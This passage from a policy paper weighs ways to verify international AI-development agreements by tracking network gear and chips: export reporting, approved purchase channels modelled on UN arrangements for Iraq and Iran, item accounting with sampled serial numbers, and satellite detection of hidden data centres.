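Reports on AI network gear would have to arrive faster than those filed with the IAEA. Governments have 60 days after the end of each quarter to file under the Additional Protocol, so an item exported on 1 January may not appear until 30 May. A builder could install the modules and complete much of a training run in that time. Monthly reports, like those in the November rule, would cut the longest delay to a little over a month.

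The proposals so far contain little about network gear. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a registry of AI chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but the comparison has no category for sales of switches or transceivers. Sales records appear only as one of many ways to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that statements and private documents from data-centre suppliers could help reveal hidden facilities, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. They give the idea two sentences and list it among their less robust, supplementary measures.

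### Approved channels for one country

Governments that distrust a particular country can make it buy through a single office. In March 1996 the UN Security Council did this to Iraq through Resolution 1051. Iraq and the supplier's government each had to report any sale of listed dual-use goods to a joint unit of the IAEA and the UN Special Commission, which was responsible for Iraq's banned non-nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then visit the site where Iraq said it would use the goods. A false notice from one side would conflict with an accurate notice from the other, and the inspectors could check both against the goods.

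The scheme lost its best means of verification when the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Two years later, Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes without telling the UN.

The nuclear deal with Iran included a more cooperative channel, which operated from January 2016. If a company wanted to sell Iran anything on the two NSG lists, its government sent a proposal to the Security Council. A working group of the deal's members, including Iran, normally had 20 working days to review it but could take 30. The Council then had five working days to reject the group's recommendation, so an answer could take seven weeks. For dual-use goods, the supplier's government also had to secure the right to check how Iran used them.

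The channel handled only a few dozen proposals, most of them successful. It became less useful after the United States left the deal in 2018 and American sanctions scared suppliers away. The working group's coordinator continued to brief the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2025. That September, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the earlier UN sanctions, which ended the channel. China and Russia, like Iran, reject the restored sanctions, so major suppliers no longer agree on what Iran may lawfully buy.

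An approved channel can make a secret purchase much stronger evidence than it was in Iraq, but only if honest buyers are willing to use it. As an invented example, suppose 80 per cent of hidden builders avoid the channel. If approval is quick and only 0.1 per cent of honest buyers avoid it too, a hidden builder is 800 times as likely as an honest buyer to buy outside it. If approval is so slow that 20 per cent of honest buyers go elsewhere, the ratio drops to four, so delays hurt investigators as well as traders.

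Seven weeks would be a long wait for a data centre with failed transceivers, so a channel for network gear would need standing approval for reasonable numbers of spares, which a builder could abuse. But the burden would fall on only one country, and officials could set low thresholds for that country, as the European Union did for Iran. The country would also have to declare the equipment it already owned, and inspectors would have to mark that equipment and return to check it.

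The Security Council could not impose a channel on the United States or China, because each has a veto. A channel imposed on any other country would need China to take part as a supplier, because otherwise the buyer could order from Chinese factories. Members of an AI agreement could also impose restrictions without the Council. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient for new chips, members would normally refuse any transfer of AI chips to unmonitored holders. Such a rule is useful against a smaller country outside the agreement, but it does not reassure the two largest AI powers about each other.

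### Accounting for every unit

Each plant that handles uranium or plutonium keeps a running account of its material, and nuclear inspectors compare that account with what they find, whether or not any order looked suspicious. To work out how much is missing, they add the opening stock to what came in, then subtract what went out and what they count at the end.

A data centre could keep the same account for transceivers. Suppose it starts the year with 100,000, receives 40,000, sends 5,000 to other registered sites and destroys 3,000 in front of a witness. It should then have 132,000. If inspectors find 130,000, 2,000 are missing, enough for about 1,000 accelerators at the earlier rate of two per accelerator.

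Uranium powder and gas are difficult to measure exactly, so a plant that processes them will nearly always show a small difference between its records and its measured stock, and inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. Sealed fuel assemblies are easier to account for because they are numbered objects that inspectors can count. Transceivers are also numbered objects, and many already carry an electronic identifier.

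Inspectors could read a random sample of the numbers rather than all of them. If 2 per cent of the modules in a site's books were somewhere else, a random check of 150 entries would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). To prevent the site from borrowing modules from a neighbour for the day or presenting dummies, inspectors would have to arrive at short notice, visit linked sites at the same time and read the identities from working equipment.

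Complete accounts would address weaknesses in more of the premises than any other arrangement. They would pool the records, and they would work even if large orders were common. It would matter less whether AI gear could be separated from other network gear, since the accounts could cover every module above a low speed without anyone having to guess its purpose. If inspectors could enter the factories, they could see domestic supply too. But accounts wouldn't change how much network gear a builder needs, and one who managed with fewer links would need to steal fewer modules.

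All this would require an agency with its own inspectors and China's full participation, since secret production wouldn't show up in an account that starts after goods leave the factory. It would also be expensive. At the early 2026 rate, factories make about 80 million data-centre transceivers a year. Losing track of 0.1 per cent of them would leave 80,000 missing each year, more than enough for two clusters of 16,000 accelerators. To keep the annual loss below what one such cluster needs, the system could lose track of no more than one transceiver in 2,500.

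AI chips are better suited to complete accounting than transceivers are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, which is about a quarter of the number of transceivers made in one year. Each chip is also worth far more than a transceiver. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory used beside them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several linked sites can share one training run.

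Most of the proposals therefore apply item accounting to chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips, follow new ones from production and monitor their use. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Tracking network gear could not help enforce a limit that low, because 16 accelerators fit in two servers, which a few cables can connect.

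Network gear might help investigators find larger clusters built from chips sold before the accounts began. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for some 60 clusters of 16,000 chips. A builder who had collected old chips from many places would still have to connect them, and new orders for switches and transceivers might reveal the site.

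Satellites can't reliably find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, without deliberate concealment, satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for their size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. Clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100s need roughly 2,000 to 20,000 transceivers. Supplier records would add most to satellite detection in this range, but ordinary orders of that size are also very common, so the records would have to show where the transceivers were delivered.

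Network gear can also be useful at sites that inspectors already know about. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside. The chips could still answer users' questions efficiently but could not work together on a large training run. Inspectors would enforce this by examining the site's wiring, without needing sales records.

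Every account has to start with a declaration of what already exists, and later bookkeeping may never reveal what a dishonest declaration left out. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, but the agency's samples contained traces of past processing which indicated that it had done so several times. Transceivers carry no such traces, and if a country left 32,000 modules out of its first declaration, its accounts could balance every year afterwards while those modules connected a hidden cluster.
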